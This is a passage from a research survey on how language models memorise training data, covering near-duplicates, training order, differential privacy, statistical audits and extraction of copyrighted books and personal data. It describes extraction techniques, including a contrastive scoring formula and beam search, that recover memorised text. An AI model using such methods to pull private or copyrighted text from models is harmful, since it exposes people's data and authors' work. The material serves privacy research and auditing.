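Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, calculated how much a near-duplicate contributes to memorisation compared with an exact copy, using four models with roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. A near-duplicate with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 as much as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced contributed 0.13 to 0.19 as much. Overlap in wording mattered much more than meaning, since near-duplicates whose replacement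 tokens made sense in context contributed only slightly more than those with random replacements.

They then searched SlimPajama, a training dataset whose creators had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-duplicates that differed in about 10% of their tokens. If each near-duplicate counts as at least 0.6 of a copy, together they add the equivalent of at least 1,800 copies, which makes the effective repetition nearly three times the exact count. This casts doubt on studies that relate memorisation to the number of exact copies in natural data, including the one by Kandpal and colleagues, because some of the text they counted as rare may have had many near-duplicates.

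Repeated wording matters less for memorising facts than for memorising exact text. Wei and colleagues trained a Hubble model on differently worded versions of each biography instead of identical copies. When the training data contained many versions of each biography, the 8-billion-parameter model was better at supplying details from the person's name alone than the model trained on identical copies. Rewording a document is therefore a poor way to protect the personal information in it, and may make that information easier to retrieve.

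### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Exact repetition, patterns and near-duplicates can all lead a model to reproduce text, so a single count of memorised passages combines cases with different causes. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia had memorised into three groups, using the prefix test with a prefix and a suffix of 32 tokens each.

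| Group | Rule | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | At least 6 copies in the training data | Software licences, religious texts, standard web page code |
| Reconstructed | A short repeating pattern or a rising number sequence | Chapter indexes, numbered lists in code |
| Recollected | Everything else | Legal and religious texts, code that follows looser templates |

Recited text made up most of the memorised passages in every model. Recollected text grew fastest with model size, from 4.49% of memorised passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one. The share of reconstructed text barely changed, so small models were already nearly as good as large ones at continuing simple patterns.

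A model can reconstruct a passage it never saw, so the reconstructed group is not memorisation in the sense of storing a particular text. The recollected group, which is defined by rarity, is harder to interpret. It includes legal and religious texts, which exist in many versions, and this suggests that near-duplicates are involved. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model learns the small differences between versions. However, they did not find that rare passages with many close matches were more likely to be memorised, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. Huang and colleagues examined the rare passages in their own study by hand and found that all of them were miscounted or predictable, so the recollected share is probably an upper limit on how much truly rare text Pythia stored.

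### When in training a model stores text

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked recited and recollected passages through Pythia's training and compared them with passages that had similar numbers of copies but that the final model could not reproduce. The recited passages became easier to predict than their comparison group after 256 updates, and the recollected ones after about 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By 10,000 updates, the 1-billion-parameter model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, but the model reproduced complete 32-token continuations only later.

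The difference appears surprisingly early for recollected text. These passages had at most five copies, and if the copies were scattered at random, the chance that any fell in the first 1% of training was only about 5%. Most of the early difference must therefore come from something other than having seen the passage, such as near-duplicates or ordinary predictability.

Eichin and colleagues also asked why only some passages need repetition. Each update to the weights makes some text more probable and other text less probable. The researchers estimated these effects for every passage at each saved checkpoint. Training on other data tended to undo what the model had stored of recited passages, so the model needed to see them repeatedly. Such training had little effect on recollected passages, which could persist without repetition.

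The study has a selection effect because it chose passages that the final model had memorised, so the sample excluded any rare passages that other data had overwritten. Each group also had only 32 passages, and the team estimated the effects from simulated updates because Pythia's developers did not publish everything needed to recalculate the real updates.

Eichin and colleagues left out reconstructed text. Prashanth and colleagues found that the amount of reconstructed text in the largest Pythia model rose suddenly about 86% of the way through training, perhaps because the model had learned to continue more complicated templates.

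To test the effect of timing directly, Wei and colleagues trained six Hubble models with 1 billion parameters, with the planted texts appearing only during one half or one quarter of training. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive data early in training. This result is compatible with the early storage that Eichin and colleagues found in Pythia, because the passages Pythia recited kept recurring during training, while the texts planted only in the first quarter did not.

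In the master's thesis *The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting*, Leybzon (2024) instead tentatively recommends keeping sensitive data away from both the beginning and the end of training, because passages that the model memorised early were more likely to stay. Leybzon tested about 1.2 million document openings on 112 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open model. The model had memorised 44,559 of them at one or more checkpoints, but only 26,423 at the final checkpoint and 1,127 at every checkpoint after the start. It often forgot a passage and later memorised it again.

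The two studies have similar findings about the end of training. Hubble provides stronger evidence about the beginning, because Wei and colleagues chose at random which texts to plant and controlled when the model saw them. Leybzon observed which passages stayed memorised, and the ones a model learns early may be easier to learn or have more near-duplicates. But the Hubble timing experiments used only small models and 100 billion tokens, and larger models forget less.

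### Training with differential privacy

Deduplication and ordering reduce the risk for typical text but guarantee nothing about a particular secret. Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one training example. A training method is differentially private if, for any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

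Here ε limits how much one training example can change the result, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, adding the example can make any outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. This limit applies to every model that training could produce, so it also holds for any prompt people later use, including ones no tester has thought of.

The usual method calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. A single example then has too little influence to stand out from the noise. Carlini and colleagues tested this in *The Secret Sharer* on their small network with one planted canary. The loss in the table measures prediction error on new text, so lower is better.

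| Training | ε | Loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no guarantee | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private | 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

Researchers could extract the canary only from the network with ordinary training. At ε = 0.65, the canary's exposure was about the same as for one the network had never seen, but the loss was 44% higher than with ordinary training. Private training took 10 to 100 times as long. An ε of a billion guarantees nothing in practice, yet it lowered exposure almost as much as the strict settings. Adding a little noise and limiting each example's influence may therefore be enough to stop this kind of extraction, but without a guarantee, a better attack might still succeed.

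The guarantee applies to one training example, but people often want to protect something that appears in several. If a secret appears in ten examples, the limit for all ten together is e^(10ε), again ignoring δ, which is a factor of about 22,000 at ε = 1. Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers need to remove duplicates even when they train with differential privacy. Near-duplicates add up in the same way. Similarly, to protect a person whose details appear in many documents, developers would have to treat all of those documents as one unit. For Smart Compose, Carlini and colleagues recommend limiting how much the model learns from any small group of users, as well as adding noise.

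### From planted text to natural text

Models memorise secrets that nobody planted in their training data. Using emails from the energy company Enron that US regulators had made public, Carlini and colleagues trained small networks on individual employees' messages. The messages contained ten credit card and social security numbers, with exposures ranging from 10 to 52, and the team extracted three of them from the networks.

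Results for one kind of planted text may not hold for another. One of the networks in *The Secret Sharer* stored random digits more easily than random words, and Pythia stored ordinary prose more easily than shuffled prose. A developer who tests a model only with random codes could underestimate how well it stores correspondence or medical notes.

Planted text is also more isolated than natural text. The Hubble team removed matching documents to get exact counts, but a real news article may have thousands of near-duplicates, quotations and summaries around it. Wei and colleagues tested for one effect of this related text by planting passages from popular and unpopular books. They expected the model to store the popular ones better, because other web pages discuss them, but found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger. They planted short passages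 a fixed number of times, so the experiment does not show how well a model stores a popular book that web pages quote constantly.

Like the prefix test, canary tests rely on knowledge that outsiders usually lack, here the exact format of the secret. Hubble's accuracy fell sharply when it received only a person's name, which suggests that such knowledge makes a large difference.

Commercial models are much larger than the ones in these experiments and have far more training data. Hubble's largest dataset had 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. If only relative frequency mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion. But larger models need fewer copies to memorise a sequence, and none of these experiments measured how the two effects combine at that scale.

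## Measuring memorisation when the training data is known

Experiments with planted text need models small enough to train several times. To study larger ones, researchers rely on the finished models that developers release, sometimes with the training data. When the data is available, they can run the prefix test on passages they know were in it. These audits provide less evidence than planted text about why a model stored a passage, because researchers can't choose how often it appeared. But the audits can show how much a real model has stored, if researchers can distinguish memorised text from good guesses.

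### How memorisation grows

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Carlini and colleagues, was the first large audit of this kind. Earlier work on GPT-2 had identified about 600 memorised passages by hand, or 0.00000015% of its training data. Carlini's team used the training data itself to prompt GPT-Neo, four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The developers had trained these models on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of web pages, books and code. Testing the whole collection would have taken over 30 years on one graphics processor, so the team used samples.

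One sample was drawn at random from the Pile. The other contained 1,000 passages for each combination of length and number of copies, with lengths from 50 to 500 tokens and up to about 900 copies. The second sample is useful for seeing how memorisation changes with length and repetition, but it doesn't show what share of the Pile a model has stored, because it contains far more repeated text than the Pile does.

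In the second sample, a tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of passages that the model completed exactly. The share also rose with the logarithm of both the number of copies and the prefix length, so each doubling of either one added a roughly constant amount.

Larger models are also better at predicting text they have never seen, which could produce the same trend. To check, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. Most of its successes were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. So most of GPT-Neo's successes came from memory. The comparison is rough, though, because GPT-2's training data may have included some of the same pages.

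In the random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced the last 50 tokens of 7% of the 1,000-token passages. The smallest GPT-Neo model did so for 4%, and the largest GPT-2 model for 2%. Carlini and colleagues estimate from these results that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the largest GPT-Neo model.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. Among passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data. A common opening can have several continuations, and the prefix test accepts only one of them.

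Larger models memorised more in every family the team tested, but the amounts differed enormously between families. Meta's OPT models were trained on data that overlapped with the Pile, yet the 66-billion-parameter version completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model. This may be because OPT's developers had removed duplicates, or because of small differences in the data. The effect of repetition was also less regular in T5, a Google model that fills in gaps in text. T5 memorised passages with about 140 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196, because many of the passages with fewer copies were mostly blank space. A trend measured in one family is therefore a poor guide to how much another has memorised.

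### From one attempt to a probability

All these results come from greedy decoding, which can miss passages that sampling would produce. Hayes and colleagues' probabilistic extraction, described earlier, replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability that the model generates the suffix.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about the "careless people" Tom and Daisy. Given the first part of the sentence, Llama 1 30B completes it exactly with a probability of 35.2%, so it needs fewer than three attempts on average. Microsoft's Phi 4 needs more than 62. Both models have memorised the sentence, but a user is much more likely to see it from Llama 1 30B.

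The team then tested a range of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 50 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that is part of the Pile. The team moved through each book in small steps, each time using one stretch of text as the prefix and the next 50 tokens as the suffix. For any minimum probability, they could then calculate the book's coverage, which is the share of its text that lies inside at least one suffix with at least that probability.

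| Model and book | At least 75% | At least 50% | At least 10% | At least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 16.75% | 43.26% | 75.44% | 90.89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.00% | 0.12% | 0.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 1.69% | 4.40% | 15.00% | 25.48% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.00% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.40% |

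Coverage does not mean that someone can type one prompt and receive that share of the book. Each suffix has its own prefix, taken from the book, so the auditor needs a copy of the book to run the test. (The near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* described earlier came from a separate experiment, which started from a short opening and used the model's own output to continue.)

The table also shows why average extraction rates can mislead. An average over 200,000 books can be tiny even if the model has stored a few of them almost completely. Extraction rates across randomly chosen Books3 passages are low for every model, and defendants in copyright cases cite such averages when they call memorisation a rare bug. We can't infer from the result for *Harry Potter* whether a model has memorised *Sandman Slim* either. In these tests, even the largest models had not memorised most of the books.

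A generation probability also has to be high enough to count as evidence of memorisation. A probability of 35% for a long, distinctive sentence is hard to explain without memorisation. A probability of one in a million is less clear evidence, because a model that writes good English assigns some probability to any well-written sentence.

### Comparison with unseen text

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues propose a way to set the minimum probability. They run the same test on text that was not in the training data, which the model can't have memorised. If a training passage gets a much higher probability than comparable unseen passages, ordinary predictability is a poor explanation.

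A matched comparison tests a model on passages from its training data and on passages it has not seen, called controls. The controls should resemble the training passages in source, format and length, and the auditor has to use the same model, decoding method and type of prompt for both. For Wikipedia, the auditor can compare articles written before the model's training cutoff with articles written after it.

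Suppose there are N controls. The auditor calculates the generation probability of each control and of the passage under test, and then

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

A conformal p-value is the fraction of all scores, including the passage's own, that are at least as high as the passage's. With 19 controls, two of which score at least as high as the passage, p is 3/20, or 0.15, which is weak evidence. If no control scores that high, p is 1/20, or 0.05. That is the lowest value 19 controls can give, so stronger evidence requires more controls.

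The formula works because, if the model had never seen the passage, the passage's score would come from the same distribution as the control scores and would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all N + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top K is therefore K/(N + 1). This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties only make the test stricter.

An auditor can choose a false-positive rate in advance. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score, because 0.001 × 5,001 rounds down to 5. The auditor counts a passage as memorised only if it scores above this threshold. An unseen passage would do so with a probability of at most 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%.

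When a prompt asks the model to repeat a sentence, as in the test described earlier, the controls score as high as the training passages. This raises the threshold, so nothing counts as memorised.

### Short and long passages on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when its training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024. Each prefix had 50 tokens, and each suffix had 10 or 50.

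| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages that greedy decoding reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of the greedy test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate, with top-k sampling | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For 10-token suffixes, the false-positive rate is 24% of the apparent extraction rate (1.84/7.54). About a quarter of the successes would therefore be expected even on text the model had never seen, though the comparison can't identify which ones. For even shorter suffixes, predictability explains nearly all the success. With a single token, the model was right for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls.

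The 50-token test gives far fewer exact matches, but each is much stronger evidence of memorisation. Its false-positive rate is 2/5,001 because the model reproduced one of the 5,000 controls and the formula adds one to both numbers. That control turned out to contain text from before 2024.

The last two rows use generation probabilities instead of greedy decoding. Many 10-token continuations are easy to guess, so a passage needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out from the controls. Almost no unseen 50-token passage gets a noticeable probability, so a probability above 0.0000089 is enough. By this measure, the longer suffixes reveal more memorisation than the shorter ones, although the raw rates are higher for the shorter ones. A passage just above the lower threshold would still take about 340,000 attempts to produce with 95% confidence.

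The same method separates the effect of model size from that of better prediction more cleanly than the GPT-2 comparison did. Cooper and colleagues scored the same 50-token suffixes with three sizes of OLMo 2, this time sampling from all tokens. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of memorised passages, after subtracting that rate, was 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.08% for the 13-billion and 11.38% for the 32-billion. At 0.1%, which keeps only the passages with the strongest evidence of memorisation, the share was about 3.7% for both larger models.

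### Books that are stored but hard to extract

A copyright holder usually wants to know about one book rather than a population of passages. To test single books, Cooper and colleagues paired four Books3 titles with newer books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They scored every window of both books and set the threshold for the older book at the newer book's highest score, rounded up to the next power of ten. The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B.

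| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | effectively none |

These thresholds are low because they are probabilities for 50 tokens in a row. A threshold of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token. No original 50-token stretch of Dan Brown's new novel exceeded this threshold, while passages covering more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did.

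The book test does not give a false-positive rate, because overlapping windows from one book are not independent samples. The threshold is only the highest score in one control book, and another book might contain a more predictable passage. However, a stricter threshold doesn't change the results much. If passages must score 100,000 times the original threshold, coverage is still 55.6% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% for *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

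Most of this text is out of practical reach. To produce a passage with 95% confidence within 100,000 attempts, someone needs a probability of at least 0.00003 per attempt. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets that condition word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that text should count as extractably memorised only if it meets two conditions:

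- its score is above the threshold from a matched comparison
- a fixed procedure produces it within a realistic query budget, with a probability close to one.

By this definition, about 56% of *The Da Vinci Code* is memorised but not extractable word for word. The budget of 100,000 is only an illustration. It applies to each passage separately, and the prompt is the 50 tokens that precede the passage in the book. A realistic budget for a curious user would be much smaller.

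The result also depends on how the person generates text. Beam search develops several candidate continuations side by side and keeps the most probable ones. Using roughly as much compute as 20 ordinary samples per passage, it recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. This included passages, covering 1.8% of the book, that random sampling would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. Measuring extraction only by random sampling can therefore underestimate what a skilled person could extract from a model whose weights are public.

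### Prompts optimised for one target

Some tests search for a prompt instead of using the true prefix. In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed counting a text as memorised if a search program can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. A shorter prompt seems unable to contain the whole text, so the rest should come from the model. Their search found such a prompt for the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take."

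Cooper and colleagues repeated this search with Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token quotation. They then tried a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said during the 2026 NBA Finals. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so it can't have memorised this sentence, but the search still found a 22-token prompt for the 23-token sentence.

The search can use any tokens, including words from the target. The prompt for Brunson's sentence contained many of its words, and a capable model can assemble an ordinary English sentence from such hints. The prompt for Gretzky's line did not reuse its words, and Llama 2 may well have memorised that line. But finding a prompt that works can't prove memorisation, because the same procedure also finds one for a sentence the model never saw.

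This is one counterexample rather than a measured false-positive rate, and Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the criterion to get it. In 11 of their 16 runs, the published code reported success even though the model did not produce the text. They instead accepted any prompt that gave the target an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. At that threshold, the model would produce a 23-token target correctly about one time in eleven. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found no false positives when they tested random strings and recent news sentences. However, they ran those checks on different models from the ones in their main results, and neither kind of text resembles a famous quotation. A proper test would need to run a set of recent quotations on the same model.

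### Completing text that was removed from the training data

The matched comparison assumes that auditors can identify text a model has not seen. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, show how difficult that is. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, and looked for 50-token passages that a model could complete from the first half. They found about 152,000 such passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model, deleted them from the data, and trained a new model from scratch.

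The new model could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages. A stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of training text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, reduced this to about 1%.

The details of the study suggest that extracting a distinctive passage is still good evidence of memorisation. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to a random selection of the surviving passages, and found near-duplicates of every one. The exact filter had missed these because of small differences. The passages that survived the strict filter were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage independently.

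Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training passage should count as training data, since the model has seen its content. By that standard, most of the 40% is memorisation. The simple patterns still don't count as memorisation, but a matched comparison would account for them, because a model continues such patterns equally well in unseen text. The experiments with planted near-duplicates support this reply, since copies with a few changed tokens were nearly as effective as exact copies.

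Whether the reply succeeds depends on what counts as a near-duplicate. If auditors could widen the definition after seeing the results, they could explain away any awkward case, so Cooper and colleagues require them to decide in advance how much near-duplicates may differ. A second experiment by Liu and colleagues makes that limit harder to set. They took texts too recent for a model to have seen and fine-tuned it on damaged copies, in which they had replaced some tokens with random ones or changed the capitalisation. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce one text exactly when about half of the tokens in each copy were random. A strict limit, such as five changed tokens in fifty, would not count those copies as near-duplicates.

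Together, the damaged copies contained the text, so the model still got it from its training data. The experiment is a good reason not to define training data by runs of shared tokens, but only a weak reason to doubt that extraction is evidence of memorisation. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive article, the wording was almost certainly in its training data in some form, but extraction does not prove that the developer collected the original page rather than quotations or altered copies.

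### Passages with one or two tokens missing

An exact-match test can also miss passages that a model has memorised almost completely. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri measure how close a model comes to reproducing the suffix by counting the corrections that greedy decoding would need. For each token of the suffix, they give the model the true text up to that point and count an error if its top choice is wrong.

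In a test on 7,000 training passages of seven kinds, with 10-token suffixes, Pythia 6.9B needed no corrections for 10.5% of the passages and one or two for another 18.7%. Code was the most strongly memorised kind, and the model needed no corrections for over 40% of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. Larger models needed fewer corrections on average.

Chen and Shokri also tried to make the corrections without knowing the text. At each step, their method compares the model with a much smaller one from the same family, which has memorised less. A token that only the larger model finds likely may come from a memorised passage. With their usual settings, the score for each possible token is

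score = 2 × P(token, large model) / (1.5 × P(token, small model) + 0.5)

Suppose both models give a common word a probability of 0.50, while another token has 0.45 in the large model and 0.01 in the small one. Greedy decoding picks the common word. The new method scores the common word 0.80 and the other token about 1.75, so it picks the other token.

With Pythia 6.9B, the method recovered on average 9.1% of the passages that needed one correction and 0.2% of those that needed two. It also introduced mistakes, recovering only 87.1% of the passages that greedy decoding had already got right. Based on these averages, it would gain roughly 0.8 passages in every hundred and lose 1.4. An attacker could use both methods and keep the gains, but would then have to work out which output was right.

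Chen and Shokri describe every passage that needs at least one correction as partially memorised, which covers 89.5% of their sample. This definition is much too broad, because a model can guess several tokens out of ten in ordinary text it has never seen, and a passage with six wrong tokens may involve no memory at all. Even the 18.7% figure lacks a matched comparison. The results for OLMo 2 show how much such a comparison matters for 10-token suffixes, though the proportion could be quite different for Pythia. The recovered passages are still evidence that greedy decoding underestimates what someone can extract.

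### Errors in both directions

A matched comparison can miss memorised passages if some of its controls contain training text, because those controls score too high and raise the threshold. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 Wikipedia controls, because articles dated 2024 sometimes reuse older text. At the strictest setting, where the threshold is the highest control score, removing the 12 raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. In the book test, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so the team had to find and remove such passages before setting the threshold.

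If the controls are harder to predict than the training passages would be without memorisation, the threshold is too low and the test counts too much as memorised. This error is harder to detect. Some texts have no close match, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories, because Arthur Conan Doyle is dead and there can be no new ones by him to use as controls. An auditor can compare the stories with recent mysteries, but part of any difference in predictability may come from the many imitations of Doyle's style in the training data rather than from memorisation of the stories themselves.

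The false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls an auditor might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate for a particular set will usually lie between 0.03% and 0.2%. The false-positive rate also applies to one passage at a time. Someone who tests thousands of passages of unknown origin should expect a few false alarms, and keeping the chance of any false alarm across 5,000 passages to 0.1% would take about five million controls.

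No similar calculation exists for false negatives, so the near-zero result for *Killer Instinct* does not show that Llama 3.1 memorised none of its wording. The Wikipedia and book tests both used only the preceding 50 tokens as the prompt, and a longer or different prompt might have extracted more memorised text.

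## The same passage under different prompts

The audits of books and Wikipedia articles used one prompt for each passage, the 50 tokens that come before it. In everyday use, those tokens can reach a model after a page of instructions, or between documents that a search tool has fetched. To measure the effect of this surrounding text, researchers change it while keeping the model and the passage fixed.

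### A document in front of the prefix

Satvaty and colleagues tested aligned versions of three open models, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B. They drew 50,000 passages at random from the web pages in the Pile, used 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each as the prefix, and took the next 32 tokens as the suffix. They then calculated the suffix's generation probability with the prefix alone, with a related document before the prefix, and with an unrelated document before it. The documents came from a collection of 67,655 technical questions, biomedical abstracts and encyclopedia articles. They used a search program to select the closest match to the prefix as the related document and the most distant as the unrelated one.

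They count a passage as exposed if the probability of its suffix is above about one in nine million (a natural logarithm above −16). They report how many passages are exposed in each situation and the overlap between each pair of sets (the number of passages in both, divided by the number in either). The number of passages that changed status can be calculated from these figures. For Llama with a 32-token prefix, 116 passages were exposed without a document and 106 with an unrelated one. The overlap was 0.721, so 93 passages were in both sets.

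| Model | Prefix length | Exposed without a document | Still exposed after an unrelated document | No longer exposed | Newly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 93 | 23 | 13 |
| | 64 | 384 | 364 | 20 | 20 |
| | 128 | 659 | 639 | 20 | 26 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 65 | 22 | 15 |
| | 64 | 325 | 299 | 26 | 20 |
| | 128 | 582 | 554 | 28 | 26 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
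| | 64 | 285 | 265 | 20 | 10 |
| | 128 | 571 | 555 | 16 | 13 |

Most exposed passages stay exposed whatever document comes first. Satvaty and colleagues call these the context-robust core, and call the passages that change status the context-sensitive boundary. An unrelated document hides a fifth of Llama's exposed passages with a 32-token prefix but only 3% with a 128-token prefix, mainly because the core grows from 93 passages to 639. The number of passages that change status also rises slightly, from 36 to 46.

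The total can stay the same even when the exposed passages change. With a 64-token prefix, Llama exposed 384 passages both with and without the unrelated document, but adding the document hid 20 passages and revealed 20 others. An auditor who tested the prefix alone would have missed the 20 new ones. Satvaty and colleagues say that documents hide more passages than they reveal, and the counts for the shorter prefixes mostly support this. With 128 tokens, the numbers hidden and revealed are nearly equal.

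Almost all the passages that change status were already close to the threshold, partly because a tiny change is enough to move a passage from just above −16 to just below it. But some changes in probability are enormous. The probability that Llama would continue a standard paragraph from a business directory was about one in 17, but it fell to about one in 3 × 10²¹ after a document about plotting the results of a statistical factor analysis. For Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", the probability rose. Llama produced the next 32 tokens with a probability of about one in 1.7 billion when given the first lines alone, and one in 6,700 after a document that included a question about a word for someone who loves silence. Both documents shared a word or a theme with the passage that followed, so an auditor cannot use such an overlap to predict which way the probability will move.

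Satvaty and colleagues also conclude that related documents tend to suppress a passage more than unrelated ones do. For Llama with 32-token prefixes, the median suffix was about 3.5 times less probable after the related document than after the unrelated one. With 128 tokens there was almost no difference. This result is less certain than the others. It is said to cover the passages exposed in at least one of the three situations. For Llama with the shortest prefix, the reported number of these is 318, which is more than the sizes of the three sets added together. The number of passages exposed after a related document is also identical in two separate experiments, one with extra instructions in the prompt and one without, for every model and prefix length. This suggests that one set of figures is in the wrong table.

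### How much of the core is memory

A passage can count as exposed even if a user is unlikely to see it. At the threshold, someone would need about six million attempts for an even chance of getting the suffix. Satvaty and colleagues consider that many attempts realistic for an automated attack. They also found the same division into a core and a boundary when they repeated the analysis with thresholds from about one in 22,000 to one in 3.6 billion.

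It is less clear that the core consists of memorised text, because the study has no matched comparison with unseen text. When Cooper and colleagues made such a comparison for OLMo 2 32B, a 50-token suffix needed a probability about 80 times higher than this threshold to be distinguished from unseen text at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Shorter suffixes are easier to guess, so 32 tokens would probably need a higher threshold still. That comparison is only a rough guide because it used another model and Wikipedia text, but it suggests that some of the exposed passages may be predictable rather than memorised.

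One of the published examples, a forum post in which the author pasted the same complaint twice, supports this suspicion. The 64-token prefix contains the whole complaint and the first words of the repetition, and the suffix is the rest of the repetition, so Falcon could copy the suffix from the prompt. The suffix's probability rose from about one in 1.2 billion to one in 270 when a document about a video game came before the prefix, and the study counts the suffix as a memorised passage that context revealed.

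Common text would also look robust, because a stock phrase stays likely in many contexts. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a check for this:

score = P(suffix | its own prefix) / P(suffix)

The denominator is the suffix's probability without that prefix. A name such as "United States of America" scores low because it is likely after many prefixes. A high score means that the suffix depends on its prefix, which is stronger evidence that the model learned the two together. Satvaty and colleagues changed the document but always kept the prefix, so their core could contain both suffixes that depend on the prefix and suffixes that are likely without it. The core's growth with longer prefixes is ambiguous for the same reason, since more context also makes unseen text easier to predict.

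The models also may not have trained on these passages, which come from the Pile's copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Satvaty and colleagues note that all three model families trained on text from Common Crawl, but they do not show that the training data included these particular pages. The archive contains many snapshots of the web, and developers filter them differently, so a page in the Pile may be missing from another dataset. Outsiders can't check this for Llama 3 because Meta has not released the model's training data.

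With the same weights and the same prefix, adding a document to the prompt can change the probability of a continuation by a factor of thousands or more. The format of the prompt can matter even more than the document. Putting the prefix inside a chat template, which uses markers to separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, substantially reduced measured memorisation for every model and prefix length. The continuation then had to follow a marker that wasn't at that point in the original text. A low result from a chatbot may therefore reflect the format rather than what the model has stored.

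### Where the prefix starts

In the Satvaty experiment, longer prefixes made extraction easier. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found that where the prefix starts can matter more than how long it is. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of them from out-of-copyright books. They cut the books into segments of 8,192 tokens and included 500 segments at each of several frequencies, with a maximum of 128 appearances per segment.

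The first 50 tokens of a segment were a very effective prompt. Of the segments the largest model was trained on 128 times, it continued 248 word for word for the next 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words. But when the prefix started 64 or 128 tokens further into the segment, recall fell sharply in all three models. Longer prefixes made up for some of the loss, but never all of it.

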